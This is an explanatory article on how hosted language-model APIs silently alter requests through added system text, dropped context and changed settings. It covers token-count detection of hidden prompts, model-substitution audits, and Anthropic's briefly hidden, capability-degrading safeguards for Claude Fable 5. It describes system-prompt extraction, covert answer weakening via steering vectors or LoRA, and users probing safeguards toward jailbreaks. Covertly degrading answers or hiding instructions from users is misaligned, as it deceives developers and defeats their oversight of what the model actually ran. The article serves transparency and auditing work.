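# Silent changes to requests in hosted language model APIs: added prompt text, dropped context and altered settings

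## What happens to a request before the model sees it

A large language model continues a passage of text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Most organisations that use these models do not run them on their own machines. Their programs, called clients, send text over the internet to a host, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API).

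The client sends a request, which consists of messages and settings. Several processing steps turn it into the effective request, which is the full sequence of text units and the settings that the model runs on. The client controls almost none of those steps. Some only translate the messages into a form the model can take. Others add instructions, leave out part of a conversation or alter a setting, and the response may still look normal. A silent request mutation is a change between the request and the effective request that nobody tells the client about when it happens.

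Silent changes to requests matter to anyone who builds on a hosted model or measures one. A developer who spends a week tuning a prompt and a researcher who publishes a model's score at a given temperature both assume that the model ran with the prompt and settings they sent.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a railway's website has a help desk built on a hosted model. A passenger has asked for the earliest Sunday train from Leeds to York, the model has answered, and the passenger now types "And the last one?" The railway's program sends a request containing a system message ("Answer timetable questions in one sentence"), the first question, the first answer and the new question. The request also sets the temperature to 0.7 and limits the output to 200 tokens.

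Most language models are stateless (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*), meaning they do not remember earlier questions and answers. The client therefore sends the whole conversation with every request, and any company that handles the request on its way to the model can shorten that history.

A request may first go through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to hosts through one common interface. Developers like gateways because they can use models from many companies with one account and one request format. A gateway can do more than forward requests. According to *Router Metadata*, a documentation page from the gateway OpenRouter, its router picks a host for every request and may also compress the conversation, run guardrails (automatic checks on content), call tools and retry with another host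 if one fails.

One of the companies handling the request also has to fill in any settings the client left out. The railway's request gives no value for top-p or top-k, two settings that narrow the model's choice of the next word. According to one version of OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the gateway supplies listed values for certain missing settings, such as 1.0 for temperature. According to another version, the gateway leaves missing settings out and the host applies its own defaults. In that case, the same request can run with different values depending on which host the gateway sends it to.

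A gateway can also drop a value that the client set. According to OpenRouter's *API Reference*, its gateway ignores any setting that the chosen model does not support and forwards the rest. If the model did not accept a temperature, the gateway would drop the railway's value of 0.7.

The gateway or host may then add its own text. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed records of requests and outputs, describes middleware that adds defaults, rewrites prompts and injects policy instructions. Such instructions commonly go into the system prompt, the set of instructions placed before the user's messages. The client, the provider or both can write it. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, instructions sent through the API's dedicated field take priority over the prompt itself. A sentence that a host adds there could well override something the passenger asks for.

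At this point the request is still a list of messages, but the model takes a single sequence of tokens as input. Tokens are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, represented as numbers. The chat template is the fixed format used to turn the list into that sequence. It wraps each message in control tokens, which mark where the message begins or ends and who is speaking. A tokeniser then converts everything into numbers.

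The details of the template affect how well a model performs. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while the other puts a role label in front of every message. According to the guide, such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so the railway's help desk might respond to "And the last one?" by adding "and does it stop at Garforth?"

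A developer who runs a downloaded model can print and inspect the finished sequence the model receives, but one who uses a hosted chat API normally works only with messages. An article republished by O'Reilly argues that this limits what outside developers can control, and calls the limit a policy choice by the companies rather than a technical necessity.

The finished sequence then has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this limit covers the system prompt, every message, the tool definitions and the output, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Anthropic's Claude models have windows of 200,000 or one million tokens, and the railway's request uses perhaps sixty.

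When a long conversation or large document exceeds the model's context limit, the host can refuse the request or shorten it. Anthropic's API returns an error if the input alone is too long. OpenAI lets the client choose. The default is an error, while the "auto" option drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, according to OpenAI's *Module* page for the truncation setting in its Ruby library.

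### How the settings shape the answer

Only now does the model compute anything. For each token in its vocabulary it produces a score, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are plausible as the first word of the railway's answer, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At the temperature the railway asked for, 0.7, their probabilities are 77.1%, 18.5% and 4.4%. At 1.0 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A host that replaced 0.7 with 1.0 would roughly double the chance of the least likely word, and the model makes a choice like this for every token of the answer. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. At zero the formula would divide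 by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token instead.

Temperature is one of the sampling parameters, the settings that govern how the next token is drawn. Two others are top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Changing one setting can alter the effect of another, even if the other's value stays the same. With a top-p of 0.95, and software that applies temperature first, the railway's model would choose between two words at temperature 0.7, because the top two have a combined probability of 95.6%. At temperature 1.0 their combined probability is only 91%, so the third word is included too.

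Newer models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. In OpenRouter's interface, its levels run from "none" to "xhigh". According to OpenAI's *Create a model response* reference, the output limit covers both reasoning and visible output, so more reasoning can leave fewer tokens for the answer. If a host raised the effort but kept the railway's limit of 200 tokens, the model could use most of them on reasoning and stop partway through a sentence or before starting one.

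### Three kinds of change, and the reasons for them

Three kinds of change to a request count as mutations: added or rewritten text, dropped context and changed settings. Applying the model's standard chat template does not count, because the client wanted its messages to reach the model and the template is how they get there.

Some text is added for a legitimate reason. The plainest case is tool support, since a model needs some description of its tools in order to use them. A tool is a function, such as a timetable lookup, that the model can ask a program to run. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a client supplies tools, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the client's own system prompt. The client's text comes after the definitions in the published layout. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the size of the addition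 as 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, not counting the definitions. That is several times the length of the railway's whole request.

A gateway can also rewrite a request to make it compatible with a host or model. OpenRouter turns tool definitions into a plain-text template if the host has no tool interface it can map them onto. If a client attaches a name to a message, OpenRouter puts that name in front of the text for non-OpenAI models.

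If the first question and answer are dropped from the conversation about trains, the passenger's "And the last one?" refers to nothing. The model may then ask what the passenger means, or it may guess, which is worse. Lin and colleagues use the term "silent truncation" for cases in which a gateway drops part of the prompt history or the response because of its own hidden limits, without signaling it. They distinguish this from a model reaching its own limit, which is typically documented and shows up in the usage data.

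Apart from making a conversation fit, the usual reason to shorten it is cost, since clients pay by the token. MuleSoft's *Model Proxy Request Compression* (2026) announces a gateway policy that compresses repeated tool results to reduce the tokens billed. The gateway in Merge's *Context compression* first strips unneeded characters from structured data, which leaves the content intact and, by Merge's figures, can save 30 to 60% on requests full of such data. If that isn't enough, it removes messages from the middle of the conversation. In the cost-saving mode, this process starts by default once a request exceeds 70% of the model's input limit, so the gateway can remove messages even when the whole conversation would have fitted without an error. Many clients would accept that loss to save money.

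Intermediaries change settings mostly for compatibility, because models differ in what they accept. *Drop Unsupported Params* documents how LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to many hosts, handles settings that a model does not support. By default it raises an error, but a developer can tell it to drop the setting instead. Concentrate's *Request parameters* describes a gateway that changes an unsupported level of reasoning effort to the closest one the model supports. An error is inconvenient but makes the mismatch visible. Dropping or adjusting the value keeps the program running, which is what most developers want most of the time, but anyone who chose the value for a reason then gets results from a configuration they did not choose.

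Safety differs from the other reasons because the provider may be acting against the client's wishes. A host may add instructions against harmful output, and a gateway may screen requests before they reach a model. Such instructions would probably have no effect in the railway's case, but they could change the behavior being measured in a study of how a model handles dangerous questions.

The three kinds of change can overlap. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, a developer sets the reasoning effort by writing a line such as "Reasoning: high" into the prompt, according to TechRepublic's *Simple Prompting Hack for OpenAI’s New Open-Weight Models*. A host that changes this setting therefore also edits the prompt. The categories are still useful because the changes leave different traces. Added text usually makes the input longer and dropped context makes it shorter, while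 a different temperature leaves its token count unchanged.

### Documented changes and signalled changes

A change to a request is documented if the provider describes it anywhere in its public documents, and signalled if the provider reports it in the response to the affected request. A change can be either, both or neither, but discussions of hidden changes often treat the two as the same.

Anthropic's *Context editing* feature lets a client ask the API to clear old tool results once a conversation passes a threshold, by default 100,000 input tokens. The API removes the oldest results and leaves placeholder text in their place. The response lists the edits applied, with the number of tool uses and tokens cleared, so a program can read the list and act on it.

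The gateway OpenRouter documents a change to requests that it does not signal by default. According to *Message Transforms*, compression is on for endpoints with a context window of 8,192 tokens or less unless the client turns it off. OpenRouter says of its processing steps that by default "none of that is visible on the response". A client receives a record of what the router did only if it sends an extra header. The sample record in the documentation shows 42 messages compressed to 30.

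A less familiar case is a change that is undocumented but visible in the response. Suppose a host caps temperature at 0.5 without documenting it, but follows Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for a shared API format that requires every response to state the temperature and top-p the host used. The railway sends 0.7, sees 0.5 in the response, and has found an undocumented change on the first try. This works only if the field holds the value the model ran with. Sample responses in OpenAI's API documentation also include fields for temperature, top-p and reasoning effort, but a client can't tell from the number alone whether the host recorded the value it used or copied the value the client sent.

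If a change is neither documented nor signalled, the client can infer it only from the model's behaviour. A typical case would be a gateway that silently drops older messages to stay under an unpublished limit of, say, 20,000 tokens.

A signal in the response seems more useful to a running program than documentation. Developers can read documentation before choosing a provider to learn what changes are possible, but they cannot use it to check whether the request that produced a strange answer was changed, and its wording may be revised over time. Even a fully documented change is silent if the response gives no sign of it.

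### Other things that make answers differ

A poor answer can be the result of a change to the model even when the request arrives intact. The host may be running a different model from the one it advertises, or a quantised copy, in which the model's internal numbers have lower precision so that it takes less memory and costs less to run. Lin and colleagues list model switching separately from truncation for this reason, and some unofficial resellers have been accused of replacing models.

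Chance is a more common explanation for an odd answer, so a single one is very weak evidence that anyone changed anything. In the three-word example above, the untouched request at temperature 0.7 opens with a word other than the most likely one almost a quarter of the time. Clients can often send a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but OpenRouter notes that some models do not guarantee identical results even then.

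Finally, a company can leave the request alone and edit the response. It may redact a phrase, apply a filter or repackage a stream of text. Guan's proposal has separate records for changes to requests and changes to responses, which can be hard for the client to tell apart. If the railway's passenger receives half a sentence, a gateway may have lowered the output limit from 200 tokens to 10, so the model never wrote the rest. Or the model may have written the whole sentence, including the part about the last train, and the gateway cut it short afterwards.

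## Hidden system text found by counting tokens

Hosts charge by the token, so a response normally includes a count of the tokens in the prompt, often in a field called `prompt_tokens`. If a host adds a paragraph of instructions to the client's prompt, that count should go up. A client that knows the expected count can then detect the added text without seeing it.

A client can work out the correct token count for an open-weight model, because the chat template and tokeniser can be downloaded with it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this to check dozens of models on OpenRouter for possible hidden system prompts. The paper, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, was mainly about how to tell whether a host runs the model it advertises. Hidden system prompts interfere with existing tests for this because they change a model's answers, which the tests treat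 as a sign of a changed model.

### How the count works

The method is a subtraction. Wang and colleagues put a test message through the model's official chat template on their own machine and count the tokens. Then they send the same message to the API and read the count in the response. The difference is

$$d = n_{\text{API}} - n_{\text{local}}$$

and a positive $d$ that stays the same from message to message suggests that somebody has added a fixed piece of text.

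Suppose the test message is the letter "a" and the model is Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's format adds ten tokens of markers and role labels around a single user message, so the local count is 11. The API reports 36, which is 25 too many. Because one mismatch could have several causes, the client also sends a 20-token passage. The local count is now 30 and the API reports 55, again 25 too many. If the host were using a different tokeniser, the surplus would probably have changed with the length of the message. A fixed block of added text is the better explanation, and 25 tokens is enough for a sentence or two.

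The subtraction gives the length of the extra text, but not its content or whether the host or the gateway added it. It also can't detect a rewrite that leaves the token count unchanged.

### Seventy-five endpoints on OpenRouter

At the time of the scan, OpenRouter listed 358 endpoints, the addresses at which a program can reach a model. Wang and colleagues could match 127 of them to a published tokeniser. After they checked that the tokenisers and templates worked, 84 remained, and they scanned the 75 that were open-weight chat models. The scan excluded proprietary models such as Claude because the method needs a template that the researchers can run themselves.

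The researchers sent each endpoint four messages, three times each at temperature zero: an empty user message, a single character, a single character with an empty system message, and a 20-token passage to continue. The repeats matter because a fixed message should have the same token count every time.

They then sorted the endpoints by how the token counts differed. If every count matched the local one, they recorded no drift. If every message had the same number of extra tokens, they called this a constant positive offset and read it as hidden text of that length. A constant negative offset meant that every count was short by the same amount, a sign of a shorter template than the official one. They classed an endpoint as variable if the count for one message changed between calls, and labelled any other repeatable mismatch "systematic".

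In all, 44% of the endpoints deviated from the official template. Wang and colleagues based this figure only on the single character and the 20-token passage, because empty messages cause quirks unrelated to added text.

The 44% (33 endpoints) is much higher than the share of endpoints with hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints in the scan, or 12%, had a constant positive offset. The rest of the 44% includes endpoints with shorter templates and endpoints whose counts varied. On a gateway, a varying count can have a harmless cause. According to OpenRouter's *Meta: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, four hosts serve that model, so two identical requests may reach hosts whose templates differ by a few tokens. Another endpoint, for Llama Guard 4 12B, gave varying counts that were too high on average, and Wang and colleagues think a host may have been adding text to some of its calls.

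Most of the nine constant surpluses were tiny. Llama 3.2 3B had 25 extra tokens, Mixtral 8x22B had 12, Gemma 3n E4B had seven and Hunyuan A13B had six. The other five (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 14B and GLM-4.5V) had one each.

Even nine is probably too many. A single token can't hold much of an instruction. In Llama 3's format, the markers and role label of a separate system message take up several tokens before any text, so one extra token can't be such a message. A duplicated start-of-text marker or a stray line break would add one token.

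The surplus of 25 tokens, the largest in the scan, may also have an ordinary explanation, since it could come from Meta's own template. In the format Meta publishes for Llama 3.1, the system message opens with two lines giving the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date. Wang and colleagues leave these lines out of their local count for Llama 3.1 and later models, because the template inserts them automatically and a host may reasonably omit them. A system message containing only those two lines is about 25 tokens long, including its markers, so a host that applied the template in full could produce the surplus.

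That would leave three endpoints with between six and twelve extra tokens, enough for a sentence like "You are a helpful assistant" but little more. On this evidence, long hidden prompts seem rare among hosts of open-weight models, or at least among those that include such prompts in the token count.

### A changed prompt can look like a changed model

Even a few extra tokens can mislead anyone trying to identify a model. Wang and colleagues showed this with five small open-weight models by changing only the system message and keeping the weights, sampling parameters and template fixed. The baseline had no system message, and the three variants used a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Since the weights were identical, any test that reported a different model was wrong.

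Three of the four tests look at what the model writes. MET compares the wording of the model's answers with a trusted copy's, RUT ranks each answer by how likely the trusted copy was to produce it, and an adapted version of LLMmap compares numerical summaries of the answers.

AgentProv, the researchers' own test, ignores the wording. It gives the model a task and several tools that would do the job equally well, such as four differently named functions for putting a meeting in a calendar, and records which one the model picks. Models turn out to have stable and distinct habits here. The test uses 20 such tasks, runs each 50 times, and shuffles the order of the tools every time so that a preference for the first one listed doesn't count. The share of picks that went to each tool is the model's fingerprint, $\varphi$. The test statistic is the squared distance between the fingerprint of the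 trusted reference, $R$, and that of the suspect endpoint, $S$:

$$T = \|\varphi^{R} - \varphi^{S}\|_2^2$$

Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. To measure how much, the researchers shuffle the labels that say which endpoint each pick came from, recompute $T$, and repeat this 1,000 times. They report a different model if the real $T$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled values. In a pool of 36 models, the test distinguished all 630 pairs and never reported a difference between two samples from the same model. An audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

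The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly reported as replaced.

| System message | MET | RUT | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Customer-service prompt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total, out of 15 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A system message containing only a space caused MET to give a false alarm on three of the five models. AgentProv's only error was on Gemma 3 1B, which changed the format of its tool calls under the customer-service prompt.

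AgentProv did less well in a further experiment with six models. It made no errors with a safety preamble, but two with an agent framework's prompt that included rules for calling tools. MET was wrong about four of the six models with either prompt, and RUT was wrong about all six. The tests therefore ranked in the same order as before, but I wouldn't rely on AgentProv's reported error rate of 7%, which is one error in 15 trials on very small models.

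MET's results are errors if the question is whether the host replaced the model, but they are useful for checking whether the request arrived intact, because the output did change. AgentProv would be a poor tool for that check, since its main strength is that it hardly reacts to added text.

Added text also does little to disguise one model as another. Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini pass for GPT-4o by using system prompts, including examples of GPT-4o's tool choices, but the AgentProv test still distinguished the two models. The test failed to detect a substitute model when it answered half of the requests and the genuine model answered the other half.

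### Nine live endpoints and no ground truth

The researchers then ran three of the tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints, comparing each with a copy of the claimed model running on their own machines. Five of the nine endpoints had surplus tokens. In the table, "Same" means that the test found no significant difference from the local copy.

| Model | Extra tokens | MET | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
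| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | different | different | different |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | different | same | same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | different | different | same |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | different | different | same |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | different | different | same |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | same | different | same |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | different | different | same |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | different | same | same |
| Mistral Nemo | 0 | different | different | different |

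Wang and colleagues think hidden text set off MET and RUT here, as it did in the controlled test, while the model stayed the same. That may be right for some of the endpoints, but MET also reported a difference on three of the four endpoints with no surplus tokens, so extra tokens can't explain every difference it reported.

The larger difficulty is that only the hosts know what they were running. AgentProv's seven "same" results could mean seven honest hosts, or they could include a quantised copy that it failed to detect. In a separate experiment, it accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B that MET and RUT detected. For Llama 3.2 3B, where the results of all three tests agree, the researchers suggest that the added text was long enough to affect the choice of tools. That seems less likely if the text was only Meta's two date lines, and some other difference in how the host ran the model becomes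 more plausible. The researchers describe their interpretations as correlational.

### Text that model makers add to their own APIs

There is no local copy of a proprietary model to compare against, so AgentProv uses the maker's official API as the trusted reference. All nine OpenAI models that the researchers tried through OpenRouter passed this comparison. But if the maker also adds text, a reseller that forwards requests to the official API would pass along the same addition, and the comparison would not detect it.

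Anthropic documents that it adds a system prompt for tool use. The prompt's length depends on the model and the client's settings. According to Anthropic, forcing Claude Haiku 5.5 to use a tool raises the addition from 286 tokens to 406, while a request with no tools and a tool choice of "none" gets no extra tokens. Clients pay for the added tokens. Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens* earlier listed 395 tokens for Claude 3 Opus and 159 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

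OpenAI's GPT-5 is a less clear case. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending the model the words "current date" through the API on 15 August 2025 and getting that day's date back. A language model has no clock, so the date must have come from somewhere outside the request. Willison then added the system prompt "speak french" and got the date in French, so the client's system prompt had evidently not replaced the hidden one.

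Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to print what looked like the rest of the message. The printed text described the model as an assistant "accessed via an API" and noted that code might need to parse the model's output. It set a "desired oververbosity" of 3, on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible), as a default that users and developers could override. It ended with the unexplained line "Juice: 64".

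The date is reliable because anyone could repeat the test. The rest of the text was extracted from the model, and models can make up a hidden prompt when pressed for one. Willison could not reproduce the text but thought it was probably accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. Willison also asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" without mentioning a number, and it answered "about 3/10".

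*TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a second version with the same date and much of the same wording. It adds a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and an instruction to avoid Markdown and tables unless the user asks for them. The overlap makes it less likely that the text was invented, although the forum user may have seen the first version. The complaint is that a developer whose app displays formatted text now has to counteract an instruction the developer never wrote.

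*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a forum thread from February 2026, describes how the hidden date disrupted a developer's tests of a scheduling agent. The tests used saved search results, so the model had to act as if the date were fixed. When the developer told four models to treat the date as 6 February, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, with the explanation that the developer's instruction conflicted with the system message and that it had followed the system message. This answer is consistent with Willison's guess that OpenAI's hidden text takes precedence over the developer's.

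Hidden text can also be out of date. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin found that GPT-5.4 cited its system prompt when giving June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and would not confirm later facts. The documented cutoff is 31 August 2025. Models are often wrong about their own cutoffs, so the answer alone is weak evidence, but another forum member reproduced it and thought the platform's prompt could be influencing it.

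OpenAI has since documented part of this. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it, in UTC. The guide does not give the text that supplies the date, and it lists verbosity as a separate API parameter that defaults to "medium". *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to a newer family of models, does not mention the date, but it does state that the API now places top-level instructions after the input.

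Counting tokens can work on a proprietary API too, if the client sends the same request with and without one feature. A developer did this in August 2026 with OpenAI's web search tool, as described in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. A short question about the date came to 61 input tokens without the tool and 4,497 with it attached, even though the model ran no search.

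The extra 4,436 tokens also changed the answer. It was Thursday evening in Bogotá, and the system message gave the local date. The model answered Thursday without the tool, but with it the model answered Friday, which was the day in UTC. The developer tried restating the local date after the question, labelling it as authoritative and setting the tool's time zone to Bogotá, but the answer was still Friday. When asked whether its context contained any other date, the model quoted a sentence giving Friday's date. This quotation is again text extracted by asking the model, but the token counts and the wrong answer don't depend on it.

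### When the count leaves the text out

This method relies on token counts that the provider supplies. In September 2024 a developer noticed that GPT-4o mini was replying to text the developer had not sent. According to the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the developer sent a system message containing a few meaningless tokens, and the model answered, "Yes, that's correct! I have information and knowledge up to October 2023." When asked to repeat its text verbatim, it produced "You are trained on data up to October 2023."

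This time, a reply in the thread confirmed the addition. LivePerson, a maker of customer-service software, attributes the reply to OpenAI staff. According to the reply, OpenAI appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to the system message for GPT-4o mini because the model was more likely to make mistakes about recent events without it. OpenAI preferred to add the sentence itself because not every developer would read the documentation and do it. The reply called such changes rare and the failure to document this one "a miss".

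The developer had sent 11 tokens, and the API reported 11 prompt tokens. The added sentence is about a dozen tokens long, so including it would have roughly doubled the count. With a fine-tuned version of the model, the developer sent 10 tokens and the API reported 10. Here $d$ is zero even though the company says it added text.

The sentence also reached ordinary users. LivePerson has a tool that rewrites messages for customer-service agents, and some of its rewrites included the line "Just a heads-up, I'm trained on data up to October 2023." The company moved the agent's message to the middle of the prompt, away from where OpenAI's sentence appeared, and told the model to leave the sentence out.

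A provider can have a decent reason to keep its own text out of the billed token count, because the client would otherwise pay for words it didn't write. Anthropic says in its guide to token counting that the totals may include tokens it adds for "system optimizations". It does not bill for them, so a client that checked only its bill would never find them. The guide does not explain what these tokens are.

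Developers have reported token counts from Google that were lower or higher than expected. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user points out that the Gemini API adds a client's response schema (a description of the format the answer should take) to the prompt, but the schema's tokens don't seem to be included in the reported count. In *Gemini Live API Reports Triple Prompt Token Consumption*, another user got 154 tokens from Google's counting service and 1,247 for the same text from its Live API, using a model built for audio. The difference could come from hidden instructions, something to do with the audio, or a counting error.

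A steady surplus is therefore fairly good evidence that someone added text. A matching count is weak evidence that nobody did, because a host that wanted to hide a prompt could subtract its length before reporting the total. The 42 endpoints in the OpenRouter scan that matched their official templates may well have no added text, but their hosts could also have added some and left it out of the count.

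## The invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

OpenAI added its hidden dates and cutoff notices to make answers more accurate. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that when users asked its new model, Claude Fable 5, for help building frontier language models, it would make that help less effective without telling them. After about two days of criticism, Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible.

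### A fourth topic in the system card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for risky topics. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three such topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

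The launch post did not mention a fourth topic, which appeared only in Section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page report on the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's original wording, which described interventions against "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of machine learning chips. The card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering these requests instead of handing them over to Opus.

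Anthropic's terms of service already prohibit using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical barrier would also slow down the people most willing to break those terms. In its revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own, but is uncertain how severe this risk is.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

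The original card named three example methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Only the first one changes the request.

In prompt modification, the provider adds or rewrites text in the prompt before it reaches the model. The card gave no example, but a provider could insert an instruction to keep advice on training infrastructure at textbook level. The model would process it like any other instruction.

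A steering vector acts inside the model while it runs. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that goes with a particular trait. One way is to run the model on detailed answers and on vague ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the result to the activations during later runs:

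$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If $v$ points from vague answers towards detailed ones, a negative $\alpha$ should make the model vaguer, even though the prompt and the weights stay the same.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is further training, and the efficient kind trains a small number of weights, often new ones, while leaving most or all of the original weights alone. In a common version called LoRA, the new weights form two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model adds their product to one of its original matrices:

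$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A provider can train such an add-on in advance, keep it in memory and switch it on only for flagged requests.

The original card did not specify which of these methods Anthropic used at launch. A later section of the revised card describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That sounds more like steering or a switchable add-on than an edited prompt, although it could cover all three. Anthropic may therefore never have changed the requests themselves. Either way, users would have sent an ordinary request and received a weaker answer with no sign of the change.

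The choice of method does matter for detecting the change. Steering and fine-tuning add nothing to the prompt, so neither a token count nor a request to repeat hidden text would reveal them.

According to the same section of the card, early prototypes of the safeguards caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without safeguards. The section does not give the launched version's rate of reasoning failures, which a developer would want to know.

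### How many people it affected

Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as also predicting "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of effectiveness at developing frontier models.

Only three requests in ten thousand (0.03%) are affected overall, but the share could be much higher for some organisations. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of the total, and 30% of their requests would be affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. For a company working on training infrastructure, the risk could therefore be a hundred or a thousand times higher than the overall rate.

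Some people also misreported the estimate. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the blog post that drew Willison's attention to the clause, gives it as 0.03% of developers. According to thezvi, many people on Twitter were confident the true rate was much higher than Anthropic's figure.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have had a good way to settle this. Ready's post, a reaction to the system card, includes no example of a weakened answer, and neither does Goldman's (2026) news report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Almost everything the public knows about the safeguards, including that they exist, comes from Anthropic's description.

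### The reversal

Ready published the post on launch day, and Willison linked to it on 10 June. By then, as Goldman reports, AI researchers, developers and policy experts were criticising the clause on social media, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety.

Anthropic then told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement to WIRED, in which it apologized and admitted making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's developer account promised that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology.

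The revised card, dated 11 June in its changelog, explains how this works. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees which model handled the request. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a structured category that a program can read. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback, in which case the response records that another model answered. Replacing Fable with Opus is a much larger change than inserting a sentence into a prompt, but it is disclosed to the client.

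According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June following a US government export-control directive. The company later restored access. The hidden version was therefore probably in public use for three days at most.

Some reports got the mechanism wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said researchers had found that Fable would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model", but the original card had specifically ruled that out. Anthropic openly introduced rerouting afterwards. The difference matters because a test for a substituted model might well have caught secret rerouting, but could have missed a modified prompt sent to Fable itself.

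### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. Each notice shows them whether a request got through, so they can keep changing their approach until one does. A visible safeguard has to be broader to withstand this, so it flags more harmless requests. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard gives less feedback, so the company could target it more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

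The blogger thezvi thought the policy was a serious mistake but accepts this reasoning if only the answers people received are considered. By that measure, thezvi writes, hiding the safeguard was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements. Most people doing ordinary machine learning work would have kept the full model, whereas a broader visible safeguard would send some of them to Opus by mistake.

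According to thezvi, Anthropic also clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans are almost useless. A hidden safeguard could make sense against them, because a laboratory that receives a mediocre answer may not know that a better one was available, particularly if it has never had access to the unrestricted model. But Anthropic gave up some of this advantage by publishing the policy. A well-funded laboratory that had read Section 1.5 would know to compare Fable's answers with those of other models, or to stop relying on Fable for this work.

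The argument also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic hid only this safeguard. Attackers have at least as much reason to probe the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which were visible from the start even though Anthropic considers misuse in those areas especially dangerous. Those safeguards seem to have held up fairly well. An outside bug bounty for the cybersecurity classifiers ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguard across many requests), although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

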